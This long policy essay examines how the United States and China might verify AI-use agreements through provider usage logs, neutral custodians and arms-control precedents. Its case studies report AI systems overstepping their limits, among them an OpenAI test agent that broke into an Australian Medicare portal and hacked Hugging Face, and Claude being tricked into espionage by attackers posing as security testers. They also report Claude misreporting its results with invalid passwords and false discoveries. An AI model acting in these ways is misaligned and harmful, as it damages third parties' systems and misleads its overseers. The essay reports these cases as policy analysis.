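
Much of the work on verifying AI agreements does not yet address this mutual distrust. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, explicitly leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. People in both countries want evidence. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (August 2026), Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in British tests.

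On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other authors. It examines how to turn broad aims into claims that somebody can check. The claim that no model helped attack B's grid would be very hard to test. A narrower claim is that the log contains every request a particular data centre handled in March, because an inspector could at least look for a request that is missing from the log.

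The paper divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches and treats them as complementary. For a usage log, oversight could mean that inspectors or a custodian examine the records and question the staff. They might notice that something was missing, but this approach would also expose the most secrets. Proof could mean cryptographic evidence that nobody has changed the log since a certain date. B could check that evidence without reading the prompts, but the evidence would not reveal a request that was never logged.

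Infrastructure could mean equipment in a data centre that records activity separately from the provider's software. It might catch an unlogged request if A's intelligence service ran the model in a data centre where B had equipment. Shih and colleagues caution that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing, and talks with governments and industry.

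## How governments have received company records so far

No state has yet asked a rival to accept AI usage logs as proof that it is keeping an agreement. The closest precedents are disputes in which a company described what its records showed and a foreign government had to decide how much to believe. In three of the six cases below, American companies' records supported accusations against China, and China rejected all three. The other three cases concern companies whose accounts of their own systems were late, wrong or incomplete.

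### Anthropic's report on hackers using Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's model Claude to break into computer systems in several countries. It reconstructs the attack largely from the provider's own records, which makes it the nearest public example of what State B would want after its substation failed.

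Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for weaknesses, write attack code and sort stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved each major step.

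Usage records are good evidence for that estimate. At its peak the attack produced several requests per second, faster than any human could type. Claude also received far more data than it wrote back, so it was probably analysing stolen files and not explaining things to a reader. But Anthropic's public summary mistakenly gave the speed as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

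The records were less reliable about whether an attack had worked. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. A log of its output can therefore describe a break-in that never happened, and Anthropic had to confirm which ones had succeeded. The attackers had also split the job into small tasks and claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm, so many of the individual records would have looked like ordinary security testing.

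Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but it didn't publish its reasons. It also didn't publish technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Withholding such details can be sensible, because they also show attackers how they were caught. The company notified the authorities and some of the targets, who could compare its account with what they found on their own machines, while an official in Beijing had only the published text.

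China rejected Anthropic's accusation, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The US House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the attack. Little evidence of who was responsible had been published, so both reactions probably depended more on whom each side already trusted than on the company's records.

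### The accusation that Chinese firms copied American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but American providers object when a competitor does it with theirs. The evidence is mostly in usage logs, where a distillation campaign appears as a very large number of similar questions.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic told US lawmakers that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* reports. In April a White House memo made a similar accusation, which China's embassy called "pure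 slander", according to PC Gamer.

The most detailed version came on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024. They described groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, some of which sent up to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax allegedly redirected its queries to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

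Provider logs could show all of this, but the agencies also made claims that logs alone can't support. Many of the queries came through what the agencies called "transfer stations", which resell access cheaply and hide the real customer. The agencies also said Moonshot had used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi-K3. That training would have happened at Moonshot, so the claim must rest on other evidence as well, perhaps intelligence or a comparison of the two models. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, a claim that goes even further beyond what logs could show.

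The agencies added that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld points out that the advisory contains no direct evidence of state direction. A state relying on such a document would have to separate what the log recorded from what an agency had inferred, and the agency might be unwilling to explain its inference.

China's Commerce Ministry called the US distillation claims groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Both replies were general denials, although the accused companies could presumably have checked some of the allegations against their own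 records.

A Chinese ministry had argued earlier, in reply to a threat of sanctions, that distillation is a common technique and that Washington had shown no factual or legal grounds for punishing it. So the two governments disagree about what is allowed as well as what happened. China could accept every record in Anthropic's log and still deny that its companies had done anything wrong. An agreement that defined the forbidden uses would remove the dispute over what is allowed.

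The agencies also advised providers to secretly give suspected accounts worse answers, which could make logs harder to verify. If a provider did this and the log recorded only the model's usual name, an inspector who later ran the same request on that model would get a different answer from the recorded one, and a genuine log would look forged.

### China's rebuttals of the Volt Typhoon evidence

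In May 2023 Microsoft reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state, a group it called Volt Typhoon, had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States, including in Guam. US agencies later said the group was preparing to disrupt essential services in a future conflict. Microsoft's accusation resembles State B's, though its evidence came from monitoring its customers' systems and not from an AI log.

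Microsoft published many of the traces it found, including commands the hackers had typed. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued a joint advisory the same day that included digital fingerprints of some of the files. China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center could therefore examine part of the evidence, and in 2024 it published three reports disputing the accusation.

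In April the Center argued that some of the files were connected to internet addresses that a private security company had linked to a criminal ransomware group, Dark Power. In July it accused US agencies of inventing the threat to get larger budgets and preserve Section 702 surveillance. In October it added that American intelligence had software called Marble, which could plant foreign-language text in malicious code to put the blame on another country.

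The April report made the Center's best argument because it concerned particular files that others could look up, but the argument was still weak. Criminals and intelligence services often rent or hijack the same machines, so a shared address doesn't show that they are the same people. The October report was right that a capable intelligence service can plant false clues, but that doesn't show that anyone planted these.

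Other evidence came from outside Microsoft. In January 2024 the US Justice Department said the FBI had, with a court's permission, removed the group's malware from hundreds of privately owned routers. A small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, called in the security firm Dragos, which concluded that the group had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days. The FBI and Dragos are also American, but a fabrication would have required far more people than one company's analysts.

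Beijing may not have believed its own rebuttals. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had made remarks at a confidential meeting in Geneva the previous December that the Americans took as an indirect admission. The officials reportedly linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. If the report is right, evidence that a state rejects in public can still influence what it says in private.

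China's public response does not seem to change when more countries join an accusation. In August 2025 agencies from several countries, including Spain's intelligence service, signed an advisory about a separate Chinese campaign known as Salt Typhoon. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a Spanish reporter that China opposed "spreading disinformation out of political agenda" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025).

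### Microsoft's explanation of its 2023 email breach

Microsoft's records were much less helpful when the company had to explain its own failure. In summer 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing. They had obtained a secret Microsoft key, created in 2016, that let them forge the digital passes users need to get into their accounts.

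The US State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft then sold only with a more expensive licence, so customers without that licence lacked the records to notice the same thing. Microsoft later made more of its logs available at no extra charge.

That September, Microsoft published an explanation of how hackers had obtained the key. It said that a program had probably crashed in April 2021, that the file saved during the crash had accidentally included the key, and that hackers had then stolen the file through an engineer's account. Microsoft conceded that it could not prove the theft because it no longer had logs from that time.

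The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major incidents until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, investigated the breach. In November 2023 Microsoft told the panel that the explanation it had published was inaccurate, because it had found no crash file containing the key. Microsoft didn't correct the explanation publicly until March 2024, after the panel had asked about it repeatedly. The panel's report, published in April, concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

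The panel could not force anyone to testify, but Microsoft cooperated, and both sides presumably wanted to know the answer. The panel still needed months to get Microsoft to withdraw a mistaken explanation, and nothing could restore the missing logs. A Chinese inspector asking the same questions would have received less cooperation and would have been right to be suspicious of the gap in the logs, even though a routine deletion schedule was a good explanation for it.

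### TikTok's European data on Chinese servers

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises TikTok for the EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In 2021, the Commission began investigating transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, acknowledged that staff in China could open some of this data remotely, but it told the Commission throughout the inquiry that it didn't store the data there.

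In April 2025 TikTok told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it had been wrong to say it stored no European data in China. It had discovered in February that a limited amount had been on servers there, and it said it had since deleted the data. On 2 May the Commission fined the company €530 million and ordered it to stop transferring data to China unless it complied with EU law within six months. The decision was mainly about remote access to the data from China. The Commission found that TikTok had not shown that the data had equivalent protection from the Chinese authorities, and Berlin's regulator soon reached the same conclusion about DeepSeek. In July the Commission opened a new inquiry into the storage of European data on Chinese servers.

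TikTok said its own monitoring had found the problem, and that it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data. Both statements may well be true. A company with thousands of servers can lose track of where a copy of its data is stored, and a company trying to deceive the regulator probably wouldn't have reported the error just before the decision.

The case is still discouraging for State B. A regulator with legal powers over TikTok's European business had investigated for more than three years without finding the Chinese copies, and it learned of them only when the company told it. It is also simpler to determine where a company stores its data than whether anyone has misused an AI model. A provider in State A could also sincerely promise State B a complete log and be wrong about what the log contained.

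### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal is the only one of these six cases in which an AI company used its records to tell a foreign government what its own model had done. The Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November 2026. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

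| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness that the agent had used |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
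| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian institution, it found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions. This was an internal test, so the model lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

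OpenAI evidently had records of the agent's actions in June, but nobody noticed what they contained until August. The company found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, after it emerged that its agents had also hacked the American firm Hugging Face. By early October the wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A breach can therefore go unnoticed for months even when the log is complete. Giving State B assurance about a whole year could require a similar search, and B would have to trust whoever ran it.

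Australia could check part of OpenAI's account because it owned the server. Its security staff tested the weakness the company had described and found it was real. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher admitted the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done with the weakness until OpenAI briefed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

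OpenAI told the agency by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and had created and read back a small test file, but its public statement mentioned only health statistics and internal file names. Albanese's later statement that the agent had also written files to the server was broadly consistent with what OpenAI had told the agency two weeks earlier. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) nevertheless described that claim as the least supported part of the story.

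The Australian government accepted that there was no evidence of access to personal records and did not treat OpenAI's account as a lie. But it condemned the delay and set up a task force to investigate. It was also considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents, a requirement OpenAI said it would welcome. Part of the delay occurred on the Australian side, where the email sat unread for about 36 hours and then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office.

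*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said the company would now give notice even with partial information. That is probably the better policy, but early accounts will need more corrections. While Australia can treat a correction as progress in the investigation, a rival that received one through the planned US-China channel might think the first account was a cover story that had failed.

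### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the company's account said | Who outside the company could check it | How governments responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations | The targets and authorities that Anthropic contacted | China rejected it; a US House committee asked for testimony |
| Copied models, 2026 | Chinese firms collected millions of answers from American models | US agencies; the accused firms, using their own records | Three US agencies endorsed and extended it; China called it groundless |
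| Volt Typhoon, 2023 | Chinese state hackers entered US infrastructure | The victims; others in part, from the published traces | Agencies in five countries supported it; a Chinese state body published three rebuttals |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | A stolen key had probably escaped in a crash file | A US panel, with Microsoft's cooperation | The panel found the explanation unsupported |
| TikTok, 2025 | The company did not store European data in China | The Irish regulator, largely through TikTok's answers | Ireland fined the company and later opened a new inquiry |
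| OpenAI and Medicare, 2026 | An agent had entered a portal, with no sign of access to personal records | Services Australia, on its own server | Australia accepted most of it and condemned the delay |

China's three rejections are weak evidence about how a state would treat a rival's logs under an agreement. In each case the records incriminated China, and an accused state has reason to deny the charge whether or not it is guilty. State B, by contrast, would be asking for the records. Ireland and Australia were closer to State B's position because each had to judge a foreign company's account of itself. But neither faced a hostile government that might have ordered the company to lie, and both could threaten penalties in a market the company cared about.

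The cases also can't show how often company records are wrong, because the cases are remembered for the disputes they caused. Police routinely use such records without publicity, so a list of disputes makes the records look less reliable than they are. Errors that companies have missed or kept quiet have the opposite effect, and nobody can count them; TikTok and OpenAI each reported their own problem. There is no good way to tell which distortion is larger.

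No treaty applied to any of the six cases. Microsoft had no duty to another state to keep its old logs, and China had no duty to answer Anthropic's evidence in detail. An agreement could create both duties and let the other side suspend its own commitments after an unexplained refusal. Denial would then have consequences, whereas China could dismiss the Claude report with almost none.

None of the investigations established that a government had made a company falsify its records, which is what State B fears most. They found more ordinary failures, such as expired logs at Microsoft and unread ones at OpenAI. An agreement would have to allow for such failures, because an honest mistake could otherwise look like cheating.

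Outsiders made the most progress where they had evidence of their own. The State Department caught the email breach with its own alert, although Microsoft's software wrote the log behind that alert, and the log would have been useless if the software had missed the intrusion. Services Australia had a server that OpenAI did not control, and the utility in Littleton had its own network. State B would learn much less about the use of an AI model from its damaged substation.

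## Neutral custody of logs

State B would be in a stronger position if a copy of the March log had left A's control before anyone knew there would be a dispute. Neutral custody is the simplest way to arrange this. Providers in both states would regularly send their records to a custodian, an organisation that answers to neither government, and B would put its questions to the custodian. A couldn't change a record after delivery without creating a mismatch with the custodian's copy. But the custodian would have only the records it was sent, so it wouldn't know if the provider had left something out.

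### How a custodian could hold the March log

A custodian in a third country, C, could hold either the only copy of the log or a second one. The provider would be unlikely to give up the only copy, because it needs its records every day, but a second copy is enough for B to detect tampering. If the provider's version of the sample record has a safety score of 0.07 and the custodian's has 0.71, somebody has changed one of them. Customers would lose some privacy, because the custodian would keep prompts that the provider normally deletes after a few weeks.

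If the provider sent records in monthly batches, people in A would have more than two weeks to edit the record of customer 4471's question about the relay, asked at 02:16 on 14 March, before it left the country. If a criminal in A acted alone, A's government would probably not hear of the attack until B complained months later, when even a monthly batch would already be in C. But if A's own intelligence service planned the attack, it would know in March which records to remove. Sending each record immediately would leave the service almost no time to do this, but would also show the custodian when the provider's customers are busy. The provider could hide this by sending the same amount of data every minute, adding meaningless filler when traffic is low.

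Encryption can keep the custodian's staff from reading what they store, but somebody has to hold the key. If the provider holds it, A can refuse to unlock a record that incriminates it. If B holds it, B can read the prompts of A's hospitals as soon as it gets the files. Cryptographers can also split the key into three shares, for A, B and the custodian. If opening a record takes all three shares, A has a veto. If any two are enough, B and the custodian can open a record over A's objections, but A and the custodian can also open one without telling B. The custodian could still delete files under either rule, so keeping a second copy in another country would be sensible. B could also receive a short digital fingerprint of each delivery, which would expose later changes but couldn't restore a lost record.

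B then needs a way to search the log without reading all of it. Suppose the custodian answers only yes or no, and B asks whether any request in March mentioned this make of relay. If the answer is yes, B can ask about the first half of the month and keep halving the period that contains the request. March has 744 hours, so ten further questions are enough to find the hour of a single request. The custodian would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as what each answer reveals. Its machines would also have to unlock the log to search it, and its staff might learn from B's questions which equipment had failed there.

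Finally, the custodian needs legal immunity. Otherwise C's police could search its building and C's courts could order its staff to testify. A's courts might also obtain the copy, because the CLOUD Act would require a US provider served with a warrant to retrieve its copy from C if it could. Both states would also need to permit the deposits. The US ban on disclosing prompts probably covers giving them to a foreign custodian, and China might treat each delivery as a data export.

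### A secretariat run by both rivals

A custodian could also belong to both rivals. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the security website War on the Rocks, describes a possible agreement between the United States and China on training AI models. Each state would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation and let the other state monitor it. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, in which any later change leaves a trace.

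A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of how these companies used their chips. It would compare the records with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and ask for supervised access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

These records contain no prompts, so they are much less revealing than usage logs, but Daley still worries about them. A series of totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what a rival might infer with future software from data the secretariat stores today. Daley therefore asks for "filterability", which means the inspected state should be able to check what the secretariat collected, kept and passed on, instead of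 relying on a promise to ignore everything else. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

Filterability would create a conflict over a usage log. A would want to inspect every search before the secretariat ran it, but doing so would reveal to A which make of relay B was asking about. The two sides would have to settle such conflicts by bargaining, as Daley shows with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical expert. The number of searches B may run each year would probably be a similar compromise.

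Daley leaves open where the secretariat would be, who would hold its keys and what would happen if its two governors disagreed. If both had to approve a request for access, the accused state could block it. Earlier attempts to keep sensitive records or equipment in trusted hands give some guidance on these points.

### Immunity for the copy

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, carries payment instructions between banks. It used to keep one copy of these messages in Europe and another in the United States. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly subpoenaed SWIFT for data from the American copy. European officials were angry when the programme became public in 2006 (Associated Press, 2010).

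SWIFT had kept a copy of its data where a foreign government could demand it, though it had not falsified or lost anything. The US Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP)* page says that the subpoenas allowed officials to review the data only for specific terrorism investigations. According to SWIFT's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* page, the European Commission confirmed in 2009 that the Treasury had respected the safeguards from the start. US officials may have behaved quite well, but the banks' customers had no say in their access to the data.

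At the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped storing some of the data on American servers, so the United States had to negotiate for access to it. The European Parliament rejected an interim deal because of weak safeguards for civil liberties. A revised agreement took effect on 1 August 2010 for five years, with automatic one-year renewals. It limits the purposes for which the US Treasury can use the data and requires Europol, the EU police agency, to check each American request. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that the written requests were too general to check properly. An intermediary that approves searches evidently needs rules specific enough to justify a refusal.

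A log custodian should therefore have no servers, staff or subsidiary in either A or B. It would still have to obey the law of its host country. In 2022 SWIFT cut off several large Russian banks because EU sanctions required it to, and Moscow is unlikely to see SWIFT as neutral now.

Estonia obtained much stronger protection for copies of its own records. Under a June 2017 treaty, it keeps important databases, including its land and population registers, in a data centre owned by the state of Luxembourg. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without permission, and its courts may not order a search or seizure there. The arrangement, known as a data embassy, is meant to let Estonia keep governing if an attacker destroys its servers at home.

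The treaty is a good model for immunity, since it shows that a state will sometimes give up the power to search another country's servers on its own territory. But Estonia controls the servers and the keys and can change its data at any time. If A opened a data embassy in Luxembourg and stored the March log there, B would gain almost nothing. B needs the same immunity for a store where A can add records but can't remove them.

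### Control of staff and keys

Immunity would even be harmful if one rival secretly controlled the custodian, because nobody could search the building to find out. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, sold them to more than 120 countries (Nehring, 2020, *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*). From June 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each secretly owned half of the company. They rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages, and even Crypto's employees didn't know who the owners were. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the company in 2018.

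The company's Swiss address helped make this possible. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report on the affair by GPDel, the Swiss parliament's oversight committee for the intelligence services, points out that companies in Switzerland benefit from the country's neutral image, which foreign agencies may want to exploit. Swiss foreign intelligence learned in autumn 1993 who owned Crypto. It told no minister and later used the weaknesses with American consent. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it.

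A neutral government's promise would therefore not be enough for B. Ministers in C could promise that no foreign agency had infiltrated the custodian without knowing that their own intelligence service was helping one to do so. Swiss law still lets the Swiss intelligence service work with a foreign agency to spy on other countries through a Swiss company. A custodian in Switzerland would need a treaty that banned this.

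A neutral custodian would also need to be inspected. The committee believed that Crypto never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the equipment and influence its design. A and B would both need comparable access to the custodian's machines and software, and some influence over whom it hired. The Soviet Union and China protected themselves more simply, by never buying from Crypto.

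The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky tried to win foreign trust by moving data to Switzerland. Antivirus programs send suspicious files from customers' computers to the manufacturer for analysis, and American officials feared that Moscow could exploit this. In May 2018 the company promised that an independent organisation would supervise the data in Switzerland and that every access would be logged for review, as Fortune (2018) reported. By November 2020 Kaspersky had moved data processing there for users in the EU, the United States, Canada and much of the Asia-Pacific region.

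The US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's products in June 2024 after considering and rejecting the company's proposed safeguards, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Officials reasoned that the Russian government could direct the company, and that antivirus software has deep enough access to a computer to install malicious code or withhold an important update. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) adds that some other firms' products contained Kaspersky code, so users might not know they had it. The ban took full effect on 29 September 2024.

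Kaspersky complained that the decision rested on geopolitics and theoretical concerns. This was largely true, because the department's argument was about what Russia could make the company do and didn't depend on proof that the company had done it. But a rival state has to reason this way. Storing data in Zurich offers little protection if developers in Moscow can still change the program that collects it. Likewise, storing a log in France would do little to protect it if its software came from Seattle.

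Microsoft's German cloud restricted access to stored data more thoroughly. From 2016, T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acted as trustee for customers' data in two German data centres. Microsoft supplied the software, but its engineers could reach the data only with permission from T-Systems or the customer, and T-Systems supervised them while they worked. The arrangement was meant to leave Microsoft with nothing to hand over if an American court served it with a warrant. No court tested this in a published ruling. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in October 2021.

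The trustee had apparently done its job, but the service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and lacked many of its functions. Most customers didn't value a trustee enough to accept that. Log custody would probably fail as an optional service too, so an agreement between A and B would have to require providers to use the custodian and specify who pays.

### Something to lose on both sides

The closest precedent between the United States and China has no neutral custodian. Chinese companies that sell shares in the United States need audits, and an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has to inspect the auditors' work. China long refused to let the PCAOB see the audit papers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes nearly 20 years of American attempts to get access.

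A 2020 US law changed the negotiations by barring companies from trading on American markets if Chinese authorities obstructed inspections of their auditors for three years in a row. By the PCAOB's count, audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong had signed reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion. Chinese companies could have lost access to American capital, and American investors would have had to sell their shares or trade them elsewhere. In August 2022 the two sides signed an agreement, which they have not published, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

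China then let audit papers leave the mainland for inspection for the first time, according to the South China Morning Post. More than 30 American staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. According to the fact sheet from PCAOB (2022), they chose two audit firms and eight audits without Chinese input, including kinds of audit to which China had previously denied access. They saw complete, unredacted papers, received the copies they asked for and questioned the people they wanted to.

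*China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (CSRC, 2022) gives a rather different account. It says the Americans received the papers "through the Chinese regulator" and interviewed staff with Chinese participation, and that certain data, such as personal information, first underwent "proper treatment". Both versions could be accurate, for instance if inspectors could read personal details in Hong Kong but not take them away. Washington could announce complete access and Beijing could announce that it had kept control, which probably made the agreement easier for both to sign.

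The most useful term for State B in the US-China audit agreement is that the inspectors alone decided what to look at. If State A had a say in which days or accounts B could check, it could steer B towards clean ones. China also had a role in passing the audit papers to the American inspectors. A similar role would be much more dangerous for a log, since officials could remove records on the way. With the papers, the inspectors could partly make up for this risk by questioning the auditors who had written them.

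China may also have taken some sensitive companies out of the arrangement. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited low trading volumes and administrative costs, but many observers suspected that Beijing wanted to protect their papers. A could likewise move its most secret work off commercial AI models before custody began.

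The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it inspected, and in November 2023 it announced fines of $7.9 million against three firms based in China (Williams, 2023, *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*). The quality of the inspectors' access is still unclear. In February 2026 the head of the US securities regulator, Paul Atkins, told senators that new PCAOB members would look into it. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reported suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement.

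The agreement was still operating that autumn. In October, PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis made his first visit to mainland China and watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side insisted on keeping complete access and on the same standards as elsewhere. PCAOB's *All International Updates* (2026) lists no decision reversing the 2022 finding.

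Both sides also had something to lose in the SWIFT negotiations. The Treasury needed data that was now in Europe, and the European Commission (2010) argued that the American programme had produced significant intelligence for EU members. The United States had far less reason to compromise with Kaspersky, because American customers could buy antivirus software from other companies.

### A custodian for States A and B

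| Arrangement | Legal protection from the state people feared | Who controlled access | Cost of a breakdown | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, 2001–2009 | None for the American copy | SWIFT, under US subpoenas | Low for Washington while the programme was secret | Public dispute, then new terms |
| SWIFT, from 2010 | An EU-US agreement | SWIFT, with checks by Europol | High for both | Supervised access |
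| Crypto AG | None | The CIA and BND, secretly | Customers didn't know there was a problem | Decades of spying |
| Kaspersky in Zurich | None against pressure on its Moscow staff | Kaspersky | High only for Kaspersky | US ban |
| German cloud | A trustee outside Microsoft | T-Systems | Low, since customers had alternatives | Closed in 2021 |
| Estonia's data embassy | Immunity by treaty | Estonia | Moderate for both | In use, but not as evidence for a rival |
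| Audit papers | A US-China agreement | Chinese authorities, with American choice of audits | High for both | Inspections continue |

These cases are too few and too different to show which condition matters most. The audit agreement has lasted four years even though Chinese officials handle the papers, which suggests that an arrangement can survive weak custody if both sides would lose heavily from its failure. The German cloud had strong custody but no such threat of loss, and it did not survive. The audit comparison is imperfect because false accounts cost investors money, whereas B would be judging whether A had attacked its power grid and would want much better evidence.

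A and B could combine the better features. A treaty would give the custodian immunity in C and keep it out of both rivals' territory. Each rival would inspect the custodian's machines and place some staff there, and no single party could open a record. Providers in both states would have to send every record within seconds. If A stopped its deliveries or blocked a search that the treaty allowed, B could stop its own providers' deliveries and suspend some trade benefit. The custodian would be a prime target for hackers because it would hold so many of both countries' secrets, so it should delete old records on a fixed schedule, perhaps after two years.

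Neutral custody would help B a great deal if A's government only wanted to cover up somebody else's crime. If B initially saw a 20 percent chance that A had cheated, and custody cut the chance that A could cheat and still show a clean log from 90 percent to 10 percent, a clean log would lower B's estimate to about 2 percent instead of 18.

Neutral custody would help much less if A had planned the attack. An intelligence service that knows about the custodian can have logging switched off for its account in February, or run the model on its own machines. Custody might then lower A's chance of showing a clean log from 90 percent to only 80 percent, which would leave B's suspicion at about 17 percent.

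Accounting has the same problem with records that are false from the start. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented a large part of its sales, and the scandal helped push Congress to pass that year's law on audit access. A custodian that had stored Luckin's sales records from the first day would have preserved the invented sales along with the real ones. An anonymous report had already warned of the fraud in January, based partly on evidence from more than 1,500 people sent to count customers in Luckin's shops.

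## Arms-control data recorded on a rival's territory

A custodian can store only what the provider sends, so State B would ideally make the record itself, inside State A. American researchers worked on a similar plan in the 1970s. To check a ban on nuclear tests, the United States would bury seismometers in the Soviet Union to detect underground explosions, and the Soviet Union would do the same in the United States. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, spent years working out how both governments could trust the readings.

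### What each side feared

Building a tamper-resistant seismometer was apparently easier than protecting its readings in transit. *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) reports that engineers could already make such an instrument. But its readings had to leave the Soviet Union over a connection that the Soviets could interfere with. They might replace the record of a test with one from a period when no test took place.

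The obvious defence was to encrypt the readings, so that the Soviets could not write a convincing substitute without the key. But they could not read the signal either, so they would have no way to check what an American machine on their territory was sending home. The state with the instrument on its soil, which Simmons called the host, feared espionage as much as the other state, the monitor, feared forgery.

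One early proposal, possibly by Simmons, was for the Americans to hand over each month's key at the end of the month. The Soviets could then decrypt the signals they had recorded and check that they contained only seismic data. But any stolen secrets would have reached Washington weeks earlier, and the people involved apparently considered a month too long. Handing over keys more often would have made the keys too hard to manage safely.

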